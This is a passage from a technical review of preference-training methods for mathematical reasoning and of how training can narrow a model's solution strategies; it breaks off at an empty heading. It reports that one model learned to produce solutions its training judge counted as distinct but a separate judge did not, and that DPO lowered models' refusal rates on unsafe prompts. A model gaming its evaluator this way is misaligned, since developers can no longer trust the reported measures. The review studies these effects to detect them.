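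That comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of mixing sources. Jin and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on random pairs of correct and wrong responses from its own samples, and its accuracy rose from 23.34% to 25.02% on MATH and from 76.80% to 79.91% on GSM8K. They tried several learning rates and stopped training early, whereas Lou and colleagues describe a single learning rate. On-policy pairs therefore don't necessarily make a model worse at mathematics. The gain from mixing also doesn't show that new strategies helped, because one of the three models was much more accurate than the other two and may just have supplied better solutions.

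On-policy pairs are the safer default for a model that already solves some of its training problems. Off-policy solutions make more sense for problems the model never solves or strategies it can't carry out.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary whether the chosen and rejected responses use different strategies while holding correctness and the reward margin fixed. Xiao and colleagues varied the margin, and Jin and colleagues varied how hard the rejected response was to recognize. The closest is DivPO's test with invented people, although its answers differed in details such as names rather than in reasoning. All valid answers had the same reward, so most pairs differed in how common the answers were, not in their scores.

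Researchers could use the pools in this section to test directly how the rejected response's strategy affects training. For each prompt, they would pair the same correct response using strategy A with a wrong response using A in one dataset and a wrong response using B in the other. They would match the two wrong responses for length and score, then train the same model on each dataset several times. Any consistent difference in accuracy or PCMD would come from the rejected strategy. A second version would keep a wrong response using A fixed and vary whether the chosen response uses A or B. With 64 samples per prompt, most prompts in the 90/10 example would have the necessary responses before matching, so the main work would be grouping the responses and repeating the training.

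## What a preference pair teaches the model

Until someone runs that experiment, the best guide to the role of strategy is the DPO loss itself. Its gradient, which Rafailov and colleagues derived, shows how each pair changes the model. For a single pair, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

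Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor σ(−m) sets the strength of this push. It starts at 0.5, when the margin m is 0, and falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have little further effect.

### Where the signal falls

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If two responses begin with the same text, the same terms appear in both sums and cancel, so the pair gives no signal about the shared opening. At the first token where they differ, both responses still have the same context, so the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, and the update favors one token over the other.

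After that point the contexts differ, so the terms no longer cancel exactly, even where the words are the same. The push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.01 for a routine token with a probability of 99% and 0.9 for a token at 10%, so most of the signal falls on tokens the model was unsure of.

The table applies this to three pairs from the sum-and-product problem, each with strategy A as the chosen response. Wrong A reads "x² + y² = (x + y)² − xy = 100 − 21 = 79". Wrong B finds 3 and 7 but doubles them instead of squaring, which gives 6 + 14 = 20.

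| Rejected response | Opening that cancels | What the first difference favors | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong A | x² + y² = (x + y)² − | Writing the factor 2 | Lowers "100 − 21 = 79", which is sound arithmetic |
| Wrong B | None | The identity over the search for two numbers | Lowers the correct step of finding 3 and 7 |
| Reworded A | None | A formula over a sentence | Lowers a correct solution |

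A pair can be informative in two senses, one of which is the size of the update it produces. All three pairs start with the same weight, β/2, so the size depends on how much the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities differ. Wrong B and reworded A differ from A almost everywhere, so pairing A with either of them will usually produce a larger update than pairing it with wrong A.

In the other sense, a pair is informative if the difference between its responses isolates what made one better. By this measure, wrong A is the most informative and reworded A the least, no matter how large an update it produces. If a judge chooses between A and reworded A at random, the updates cancel on average and leave only noise. If the judge always prefers formulas, the model learns to write formulas.

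### How pairs shift the mix of strategies

Pan and colleagues proved what the policy would look like if training minimized the DPO loss completely. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses in the data and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. If the developer draws the two independently for each prompt, the optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

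A response gains probability if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. The change is larger when β is small, because the ratio of the two frequencies is raised to the power 1/β.

Suppose the model chooses only between two strategies, A and B. It uses A in 80% of its samples and is right half the time, and it uses B in 20% and is right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 samples, A gives 400 correct and 400 wrong responses, and B gives 160 correct and 40 wrong. B makes up 28.6% of the chosen responses (160 of 560) but 9.1% of the rejected ones (40 of 440). The ratio in the formula is 3.14 for B and 0.79 for A, so B's probability relative to A's grows by a factor of 4 at β = 1.

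| β | B's share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 74% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.99% | 80% |

The factor of 4 also follows from counting the pairs that contain one response from each strategy. For every pair in which a correct A response beats a wrong B response, there are four in which a correct B response beats a wrong A response, so B wins 80% of these pairs. The loss is smallest when the model predicts this win rate, which requires a margin of log 4. The margin is β times the change in the log-odds of B against A, so the odds grow by a factor of $4^{1/\beta}$.

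If the two strategies are equally accurate, each wins half of the cross-strategy pairs and their shares stay the same at any β. But even a small difference in accuracy changes the mix. If B succeeds 55% of the time instead of 80%, its share still rises from 20% to 65% at β = 0.1.

Training runs stop long before the optimum, and real models can also learn to make fewer mistakes within each strategy. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size. It does show that training on ordinary pairs of correct and wrong answers can remove a strategy that is right half the time, just because another is right more often.

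B's share also depends on the source of the rejected responses, even when the chosen responses are the same. If the developer draws the rejected responses from all 1,000 samples instead of only the wrong ones, B makes up 20% of the rejected responses, and its share at β = 1 rises only to 28.6%.

When every sample uses A, the pairs contain no comparison between A and B. With four samples per prompt, this happens on 41% of prompts in the example. Pan and colleagues also proved that DPO leaves the likelihood of a response unchanged if that response never appears in the data. They assumed that each response's score can be adjusted separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all responses. B's share may therefore change, but the pairs provide no evidence about whether it should rise or fall.

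Pairing each correct response with a wrong one that uses the same strategy also doesn't change the model's mix of strategies, apart from such drift. This is useful when the model's success rate with a strategy is a poor measure of that strategy's value, for example because the model has had little training on strategy B.

### The case for close pairs

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argued that the two responses should differ as little as possible, because when they differ in many ways, the preference doesn't show which difference mattered. They sampled an answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had GPT-4 Turbo revise it lightly, and used the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. In one example, the original says that two of five restaurants in a table are in Paris. The revision keeps the outline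 and corrects the number to three, but also adds praise for Paris as a culinary capital.

They compared these revisions with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. The overlap in the table is the number of distinct tokens the two responses share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero is a loss that separately rewards raising the chosen response's likelihood and lowering the rejected one's.

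| Chosen and rejected responses | Overlap | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision, Llama's original | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Better and worse of two Llama samples | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Better and worse of two answers from other models | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer, Llama's answer | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The strongest evidence that close pairs help is the contrast between the top and bottom rows. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the chosen response in both, but training on its revisions improved the model, while training on its independent answers made the model worse. Closeness doesn't explain all the results. With ordinary DPO, pairs of Llama's own samples did better than the revisions, and on a later version of the test the two were about equal. The scores also come from the best of 18 checkpoints. Averaged across checkpoints, training on revisions gained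 2.93 points with APO-zero and lost 1.68 with DPO.

In reasoning tasks, a light revision can fix a wrong solution that uses strategy A, but it will rarely introduce strategy B, because that would mean rewriting the whole solution.

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, made the pairs closer still by comparing single steps. They built about 10,000 pairs in three stages:

1. The model solved mathematics problems in numbered steps, and the researchers kept the solutions with wrong final answers.
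2. A person or GPT-4 found the first wrong step, which became the rejected one.
3. The model continued several times from the correct steps before it, and one of its correct next steps became the chosen one.

The loss is the same as in DPO, except that the prompt includes the earlier correct steps and each response is one step long. In the sum-and-product problem, this removes the side effect of wrong A, because the rejected text ends before "100 − 21 = 79". Fewer than 500 training updates raised accuracy on MATH by nearly three percentage points for models with over 70 billion parameters. Lai and colleagues also found that the model's own steps worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4.

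Both sets of results are from 2024 and use models that are now old, but researchers have kept developing the step-level idea. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) assigns a reward to every step instead of training only on the first wrong one. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how to label steps automatically by sampling at least eight completions from a step and checking whether they reach the right answer.

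*Beyond Step Pruning* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to compare steps that is directly relevant to sampled strategies. The paper shows three responses from Qwen2.5-7B to a question asking for the coefficient of x⁵⁰⁴ in (2 + x)⁵⁰⁵ − x⁵⁰⁵, all of which begin with the binomial theorem in slightly different words. Zhao, Min and colleagues argue that such similar openings can confuse the DPO loss. By the cancellation argument, an identical opening would do no harm, but a reworded one doesn't cancel exactly, so the model trains on differences in wording that come before any mathematics.

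Their alternative splits a reference solution into steps and has the model write its own next step at each point. Each pair uses the reference step as the chosen response and the model's step as the rejected one. They keep the reference steps to which the model assigns low probability and that most improve its chance of reaching the right answer. Training on these pairs beat DPO with 12% as many tokens in the chosen responses. However, their procedure doesn't check that the rejected step is wrong. If the reference solution uses B and the model starts with a sound version of A, the pair teaches the model to avoid A. They limit this risk by using only problems that the model failed in all eight attempts.

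Step pairs taken after the opening don't teach the model which strategy to start with. *CPL* (2024) similarly objects that pairs built around the first error cover too little of the space of possible reasoning paths. It instead weights pairs by the advantage of each planning step, which is the expected success after taking the step minus the expected success before choosing it.

*GPO* (2025) includes a theorem that, when step labels follow the advantage, each step's probability at the training optimum is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(\text{advantage}/\beta)$. In the example where strategy A is 50% accurate and strategy B is 80% accurate, overall accuracy is 56%, so opening with B has an advantage of 0.24 and opening with A has −0.06. B's share would rise from 20% to 25% at β = 1 and to 83% at β = 0.1. With labels based on whole correct and wrong answers, B's share was 50%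 at β = 1 and over 99.99% at β = 0.1, so the choice of label can determine whether the model keeps using strategy A.

### When close pairs backfire

DPO rewards only an increase in the chosen response's likelihood relative to the rejected one's, so it can succeed while the chosen response becomes less likely. If the chosen response becomes 10 times less likely and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely, the ratio between them still grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse than the chosen one.

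Their simplest experiments trained a model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

A toy example shows how training a language model to prefer one token over another can lower the logits of both. The model computes each token's logit by taking the dot product of the token's vector and a hidden state, so it can't move one logit without affecting others. Suppose the vectors are the single numbers −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". To favor "No" over "Never", the update moves the hidden state in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1. The logits then change by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but both fall and "Yes" rises.

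The same problem appeared in ordinary preference data. To train models to refuse unsafe prompts, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and labeled refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, and a reward model chose which one to prefer. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on its training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

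They traced the effect to pairs whose hidden states are similar. If $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the model's hidden states along the chosen and rejected responses, their measure of similarity is

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\ \sum_k h^-_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^+_k \Big\|^2.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two sums, which is large when they point in the same direction. Computing the score takes one pass over the data before training. When Razin and colleagues trained on groups of 512 chat pairs with different scores, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell more in the groups with higher scores. Training on all the refusal pairs lowered the refusal rate, but training on only the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised it. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the chosen response's probability also prevented the drop, but improved refusals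 less.

Pal and colleagues had earlier attributed displacement to pairs with a low edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one text into the other. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement in their chat data. But chat datasets probably contain few pairs as similar as correct A and wrong A, which differ by one factor and the numbers that follow from it, so their result is weak evidence about mathematics.

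For reasoning data, the nearest equivalent to two refusals is two correct solutions with the same strategy. The label then marks one as better, though they don't differ in what the developer cares about. A correct and a wrong solution can be worded just as similarly, but they differ in correctness, which the developer does care about. Whether such pairs cause harmful displacement is an open question, so a developer who uses close pairs should track the average log-probability of the chosen responses during training. If it falls, sampling from the model will show which responses have become more likely.

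### Good chosen responses or a clear difference

Another view is that the rejected response hardly matters. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into quality levels, then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, on different combinations. The table shows their results on UltraFeedback, a set of general prompts.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
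|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. With identical chosen responses, nearly doubling the gap in reward-model scores added just 1.4 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses. Their GSM8K results don't support this for mathematics, where improving the chosen response added 1.1 points and worsening the rejected response added 1.4.

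Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from the same model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They propose that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could already write something as good as either. To test this, they had Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters answer the same prompts, and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models, raised it to 63.0. Accuracy on MATH rose from 31.2% to 42.6% with either dataset.

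The two studies' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that a larger quality gap helped only up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, which is consistent with the small effects Pan and colleagues found. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, raising the quality of the chosen responses also helped until it reached the level of the model being trained. The studies disagree about the benefit of raising it further. Pan and colleagues found large gains on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues found little improvement in the average over 11 benchmarks.

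A clear difference between the two responses can also harm a model when both are far better than its own. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer responses from Qwen's 72B model over those from the 32B or 14B model, and the likelihoods of both responses fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that Tülu was learning to avoid good behavior. This is a reason for caution when a much stronger model supplies both solutions to a problem.

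Another of their experiments shows that a model can extrapolate far from a small, consistent difference. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After the researchers trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, the average rose to 81.1. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the average after training was 6.1. No training response had close to 81 headings, so a real model's behavior can change well outside the data, contrary to a literal reading of Pan and colleagues' theorem about missing responses.

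The same could happen with strategies. If the chosen responses tend to be more algebraic than the rejected ones, the model may become more algebraic on every problem, including those where geometry works better. No experiment here tests this, but as with heading counts, the developer needs to know whether strategies differ consistently between the chosen and rejected responses. They can check before training by comparing each strategy's share of the two groups.

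### Pairs of two correct solutions

An answer key can't rank two correct solutions, so the developer has to supply another reason to prefer one. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, prefer solutions that keep only the essential steps. They assume that every correct path to an answer passes through the same few checkpoints, which they call decision pivots, and build pairs as follows:

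1. The model samples several reasoning paths. When it gets the answer wrong, it sees the right one and writes a justification for it.
2. A version of the model fine-tuned on the same dataset lists the pivots that most of the paths share and writes one short solution around them.
3. The short solution becomes the chosen response, and each of the original correct paths becomes a rejected one.

The table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B on logic questions (LogiQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and mathematics. The middle row shows the comparison method with the best DPO results. This method also trains the model on its own outputs.

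| Training | LogiQA | MedQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 15.9% | 63.6% |
| Best comparison method with DPO | 49.4% | 25.3% | 68.6% |
| Short solutions around shared pivots, with DPO | 50.4% | 28.6% | 69.2% |

Correct–correct pairs can therefore improve accuracy, at least in a very small model, but the reason is less clear. Training on the short solutions made the model's reasoning 37% shorter than training on its ordinary sampled reasoning did, so a more concise style may have helped. The untrained model's MedQA score is also below chance for questions with four or five options, which suggests that part of the MedQA gain came from learning to answer in the expected form.

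Merging more paths per question raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.9% with one path to 68.0% with three and 69.9% with ten. Cho and colleagues attribute the gain to a greater variety of pivots, but they didn't count strategies, and even paths with the same strategy would help filter out one another's unnecessary steps.

The assumption about shared pivots fails on the sum-and-product problem, where strategies A and B share only the two given equations and the answer 58. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that not every task has such a bottleneck. As evidence that pivots exist, they had people mark them on 500 questions. On 87% of the questions, the marked pivot appeared in at least one of ten samples from Qwen3-0.6B. This shows that the model can find the pivot, but not that every correct path goes through it.

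The majority rule also makes it harder to keep several strategies. If four of five correct paths use strategy A and one uses strategy B, the shared pivots come from A. The chosen solution then uses A, and the B solution appears only as a rejected response. By Pan and colleagues' theorem, B's share would fall to zero at the optimum, even though B was correct.

A developer can instead use correct–correct pairs to protect a rare strategy by choosing B over A. Doing so in every pair goes too far, because the loss then keeps falling as the margin grows and the optimum gives B all the probability at any β. To multiply the odds of B against A by a factor $k$, B should win a share $w$ of the pairs between them, where

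$$w = \sigma(\beta \log k).$$

Raising B's probability from 20% to 50% multiplies its odds by 4. To produce that change, B should win 80% of the pairs at β = 1 but only 53.5% at β = 0.1. A short training run stops before reaching the optimum, so the developer may need a somewhat higher win rate.

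## Checking whether training narrowed the model's strategies

Training can make a model more accurate but also cause it to stop using one of its strategies, and an accuracy score shows only the improvement. To detect the loss, a developer has to count the strategies the model uses before and after training, under the same conditions.

### A before-and-after check

The check has seven steps:

1. Set aside about 150 problems that allow several strategies and don't appear in the training data.
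2. Sample 64 responses per problem from the model before training and 64 from the model after it. Use the same prompt, system prompt, temperature, top-p and length limit for both.
3. Grade the final answers, and calculate pass@1 and pass@k for each model on all the problems.
4. For the strategy counts, keep only problems on which both models gave enough correct solutions. That means at least 16 each for cov@16, or at least two each for PCMD.
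5. Shuffle the two models' correct solutions together, hide which model wrote each one, and have an LLM judge group them by strategy. Use a judge that played no part in training, either as a reward or in selecting pairs.
6. Calculate cov@N or PCMD for each model on each problem, then average the differences.
7. If a strategy has disappeared, name it in the prompt and see whether the trained model can still carry it out.

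The sample sizes follow Lee and colleagues. Shuffling the two models' solutions together is an extra precaution against a judge that divides one model's solutions into finer groups than the other's.

Step 4 prevents a misleading comparison. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a PCMD of 0.5, and half are hard, with a PCMD of 0.1. If the untrained model solves only the easy ones often enough to measure, but the trained model solves both kinds often enough, the average PCMD falls from 0.5 to 0.3 after training, even though the mix of strategies hasn't changed on any problem.

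Pass@k can't replace the strategy count. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, pass@32 on OlympiadBench rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, while the number of strategies among 16 correct solutions to MATH problems fell. If the strategy count falls while pass@1 and pass@k both rise, training has narrowed the model's strategies without yet reducing the number of problems it solves.

Coverage also varies between training runs. Across three GRPO runs with different random seeds, it averaged 1.71 with a standard deviation of 0.09. By that estimate, two runs of the same method would often differ by 0.1 and occasionally by 0.25, so a gap smaller than 0.25 between two training methods needs repeated runs to confirm it.

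### How DPO's KL term affects diversity

The setting β in DPO comes from a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. One might expect this penalty to protect diversity. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, argue that it protects too little, because a single number controls two different things:

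$$\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta H(\pi).$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is large when the policy produces responses that have low probability under the reference model, and the entropy $H(\pi)$ is large when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. A small β lets the model learn strongly from the preferences, but it also removes most of the reward for spreading probability.

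Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy its own coefficient, α. The DPO loss stays the same except for the margin, which becomes

$$m = \alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary DPO. The effect on strategies follows from the earlier example in which B starts with a 20% share and wins 80% of its pairs against A. At the optimum, the odds of B against A are the original odds raised to the power β/α, multiplied by $4^{1/\alpha}$. With β = 0.1, this gives:

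| α | α/β | A's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary DPO) | 1 | 0.0004% |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.003% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 22% |

A modest increase in α therefore wouldn't preserve strategy A if training ran to the optimum. At α = 1 the strategies' shares come close to their win rates, but Slocum and colleagues found that quality drops when α is large. They got the best results with settings between ordinary DPO and α = 1.

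The ratio α/β acts like a temperature on whole responses. The SPL optimum is the DPO optimum with every response's probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled. Working on whole responses avoids much of the damage caused by flattening each token's distribution separately. In tests on chat prompts, SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO at raised temperatures on all nine combinations of measures. When the comparison also included top-p, top-k and min-p sampling, SPL was best on six of the nine.

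For mathematics, Slocum and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback pairs and drew 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, SPL's accuracy with 128 attempts was 10% higher than that of ordinary DPO and 4% higher than that of DPO at a raised temperature. SPL matched ordinary DPO's 128-attempt accuracy with 84 attempts.

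These gains could come from a wider range of strategies or from more variation in how the model carried out the same strategy. The study didn't group the solutions by strategy, so its results don't show which. The mathematics test also used one older 7-billion-parameter model, so a developer who adopts SPL should still run the check.

### Olmo 3 before and after DPO

Hou and Tang tested successive training stages of a more recent model, Olmo 3 7B Think, on 72 of their puzzles with known solution sets. On average, the most common valid solution to a puzzle made up 64.4% of the model's valid answers after supervised fine-tuning and 70.2% after DPO, which looks like clear narrowing.

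But the two versions of the model also came with different default system prompts. When Hou and Tang ran each version with both prompts, the difference between the versions shrank to 1.7 points (95% interval: −0.8 to 4.2). Switching to the DPO version's default prompt raised the share by an average of 4.2 points across the two versions. Most of the apparent effect of DPO therefore came from the prompt, although a real effect of up to about four points is still within the interval.

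The model could also still produce the rarer solutions after DPO. When extra facts ruled out all but one solution, it gave that solution in 99.3% of requests, compared with 99.9% before DPO. The supervised version's answers were already strongly concentrated, so DPO had less variety left to remove.

This is weak evidence about sampled preference pairs because the puzzles measure final answers rather than strategies, and Olmo 3's pairs contrast a stronger model's responses with deliberately poorer ones. It is useful here mainly to show why the system prompt belongs in step 2.

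### What happens under RLVR

Studies of RLVR have measured narrowing more directly, and they show what can happen when a model learns repeatedly from its own correct answers. They don't test preference pairs, though, because RLVR scores fresh samples throughout training and has no chosen or rejected responses.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for 100 steps with GRPO and with several methods that add a reward for variety. The table shows accuracy on OlympiadBench. GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, counted the strategies the trained models used on MATH problems.

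| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | cov@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.302 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.786 |
| Reward for different embeddings | 26.5% | 63.9% | 1.853 |
| Reward for different wording | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.519 |
| Reward for different equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.884 |

Every set of correct solutions contains at least one strategy. GRPO reduced the number of additional strategies from 1.30 to 0.79, a loss of about 40%. When Claude Sonnet 5 regrouped the solutions, the drop was smaller, from 2.13 to 1.79. In a 200-step run, coverage under GRPO fell further, to 1.45.

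In the table, two of the rewards for variety score higher than GRPO by margins within the variation between runs. Over three seeds, the reward for different equations averaged 1.75 (standard deviation 0.12) and GRPO averaged 1.71 (standard deviation 0.09).

To find out how the rewards changed the text, Lee and colleagues split the rise in textual diversity between steps 25 and 100 into three parts: greater distance between solutions that share a strategy, greater distance between solutions with different strategies, and a change in the proportions of the two kinds of pair. The first part accounted for 80.6% of the rise, so the model had mostly learned to write the same strategies in more ways.

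One limitation is that the problems used to count strategies came from the MATH training set, which also supplied the problems for reinforcement learning. If the two sets of problems overlapped, the loss of strategies could be smaller on problems the model wasn't trained on.

### Rewarding an LLM judge's count

If rewards for wording produce new wording, a natural remedy is to reward the strategies that a judge identifies. Lee and colleagues tried this with an open-weight judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which grouped the correct solutions to each problem by strategy. Each solution in a group of size $n$ earned a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Eight correct solutions would earn a total of 2.83 in one group but 4 in two groups of four, so the bonus favors an even spread over several strategies. They also tested a bonus of $1/n$ and a smoothed version of the square-root rule.

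| Training | cov@16, judge used in training | cov@16, separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Smoothed 1/√n | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.71 | 1.49 |

The training judge counted slightly more strategies with the smoothed bonus than with GRPO, but the separate judge, GPT-5.2, counted fewer with all three bonuses than with GRPO. The model had learned to write solutions that the training judge classified as different strategies and GPT-5.2 classified as the same one. A developer who reused the training judge for the final check could wrongly conclude that the smoothed bonus had preserved more strategies than GRPO. The experiment covered only one model size, so larger models or stronger judges might behave differently.

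### Replaying one solution per mode

D'Aliberti and colleagues used ModeBench, which identifies each solution mode with checking programs instead of judges. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on five tasks with three reinforcement-learning methods, using five random seeds for each combination. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On the Python task, the model gave more than one correct mode for 73 of 128 test problems before training and for as few as 22 afterward.

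One proposed explanation for the narrowing is a feedback loop. All correct answers earn the same reward, but a mode that starts out slightly more common appears in more samples and so receives more updates, which make it even more common. A rare mode eventually stops appearing in the samples, so training can no longer reinforce it.

To break the loop, they stored the first correct solution the model produced in each mode, up to 16 modes per problem. At regular intervals, they trained the model to raise the probability of every stored solution with equal weight, so a mode it had found once counted as much as one it had found a hundred times.

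D'Aliberti and colleagues report that replay reversed the collapse. For all three models they trained, replay produced higher pass@8 and PCMD, averaged over the five tasks, than the same training without it. At the second difficulty level of the graph-coloring task, for example, a 0.5-billion-parameter model ended with 1.55 effective modes with replay and 1.04 without it.

Storing the modes and weighting them equally both mattered. When the researchers instead replayed modes in proportion to how often the model found them, the model produced about 0.6 fewer modes per graph-coloring problem, and its solve rate within eight attempts was 6.6 percentage points lower.

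They also tried a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. A stronger penalty preserved more modes but lowered pass@8. The penalty can preserve only the variety that the starting model already has, whereas replay is limited by what the model finds during training. Replay also needs a reliable way to recognize a new mode. In ModeBench a program does this, but ordinary mathematics solutions have no reliable equivalent.

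### Fine-tuning on varied solutions

Supervised fine-tuning can also widen a model's range of strategies. Ju and colleagues improved pass@16 by training on varied solutions, and Handa and colleagues found that training on GuidedSampling output raised the number of concepts per problem from 1.67 to 3.03. The concept count measures variety in strategies more directly than pass@16 does, though it probably overstates the number of strategies.

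In a better-controlled experiment, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B separately on two datasets in which each response contained three solutions to a problem. In one dataset, the three solutions used different strategies. In the other, they presented a single strategy in three formats. When the models then wrote three solutions to each OlympiadBench problem, average accuracy was 67.6% after training on different strategies and 55.5% after training on different formats. With an ordinary prompt for one solution, the two models were about equally accurate.

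The benefit depended on whether the model could carry out the alternative strategies. It was 11.7 points on problems where Qwen3-4B could follow several strategies, and 3.5 points (with an interval that included zero) on problems where only a stronger model could. On AIME problems, the model trained on different strategies had higher average accuracy but solved slightly fewer of the problems in at least one attempt.

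*FlowBalance* also reported more varied strategies than GRPO. But Huang and colleagues compared trained models only with one another, so their result shows less narrowing than under GRPO, not more variety than the starting model had.

### Why Poly-EPO's result looks different

Orney and colleagues also used a judge's groups as a training reward, and report that the number of strategies rose. Their method, Poly-EPO, scores sets of responses instead of single ones. For each problem, the model writes eight responses, which form 70 possible sets of four. The score of a set is

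$$\text{share of correct responses} \times \frac{\text{number of distinct strategies}}{4}.$$

Each response's credit is then the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets. A set of four correct solutions that all use strategy A scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. Replacing one of them with a correct solution that uses strategy B raises the score to 0.5, and even a failed attempt at B raises it to 0.375. A new strategy can therefore gain probability before the model has learned to carry it out. In the failed experiment, only correct solutions could earn the bonus.

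On mathematics problems, the number of strategies among Qwen3-4B-Base's correct responses rose steadily under Poly-EPO but declined under GRPO after about 200 steps. It stayed roughly flat with a bonus for individual responses in small groups, much like the $1/n$ bonus above. Poly-EPO and the individual bonus used the same judge, so this comparison suggests that scoring whole sets helps.

But that judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, produced both the training reward and the count, and no separate judge checked the mathematics results. It also makes finer distinctions than the judge Lee and colleagues used, so some of the increase could come from differences that their judge would not count.

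The count also doesn't control for the number of correct responses, so better accuracy alone could raise it, although better accuracy can't explain the decline under GRPO.

Other evidence for Poly-EPO does not depend on a judge. Poly-EPO raised pass@k by up to 20% on mathematics benchmarks, while GRPO's pass@k fell below the untrained model's from as few as 32 attempts. Poly-EPO's responses also diverged earlier in the text, and its final answers were more varied without lowering majority-vote accuracy. These results make it less likely that the added diversity is purely cosmetic. But none of them identifies strategies, since responses can diverge at a choice between "so" and "therefore", and varied final answers include wrong ones.

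On a simpler task, where the model had to find any pair of numbers that satisfies a polynomial equation, Poly-EPO again found far more correct solutions than GRPO. Each distinct pair counted as a different solution, so the model had no judge's opinion to exploit. Poly-EPO's answers were more varied, but they may all come from one method.

Poly-EPO may therefore have avoided the earlier failure, but the published evidence can't confirm this for mathematics. Using a separate judge to regroup saved responses from before and after training, with equal numbers of correct solutions from each, would resolve most of the uncertainty.

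### What should carry over to DPO

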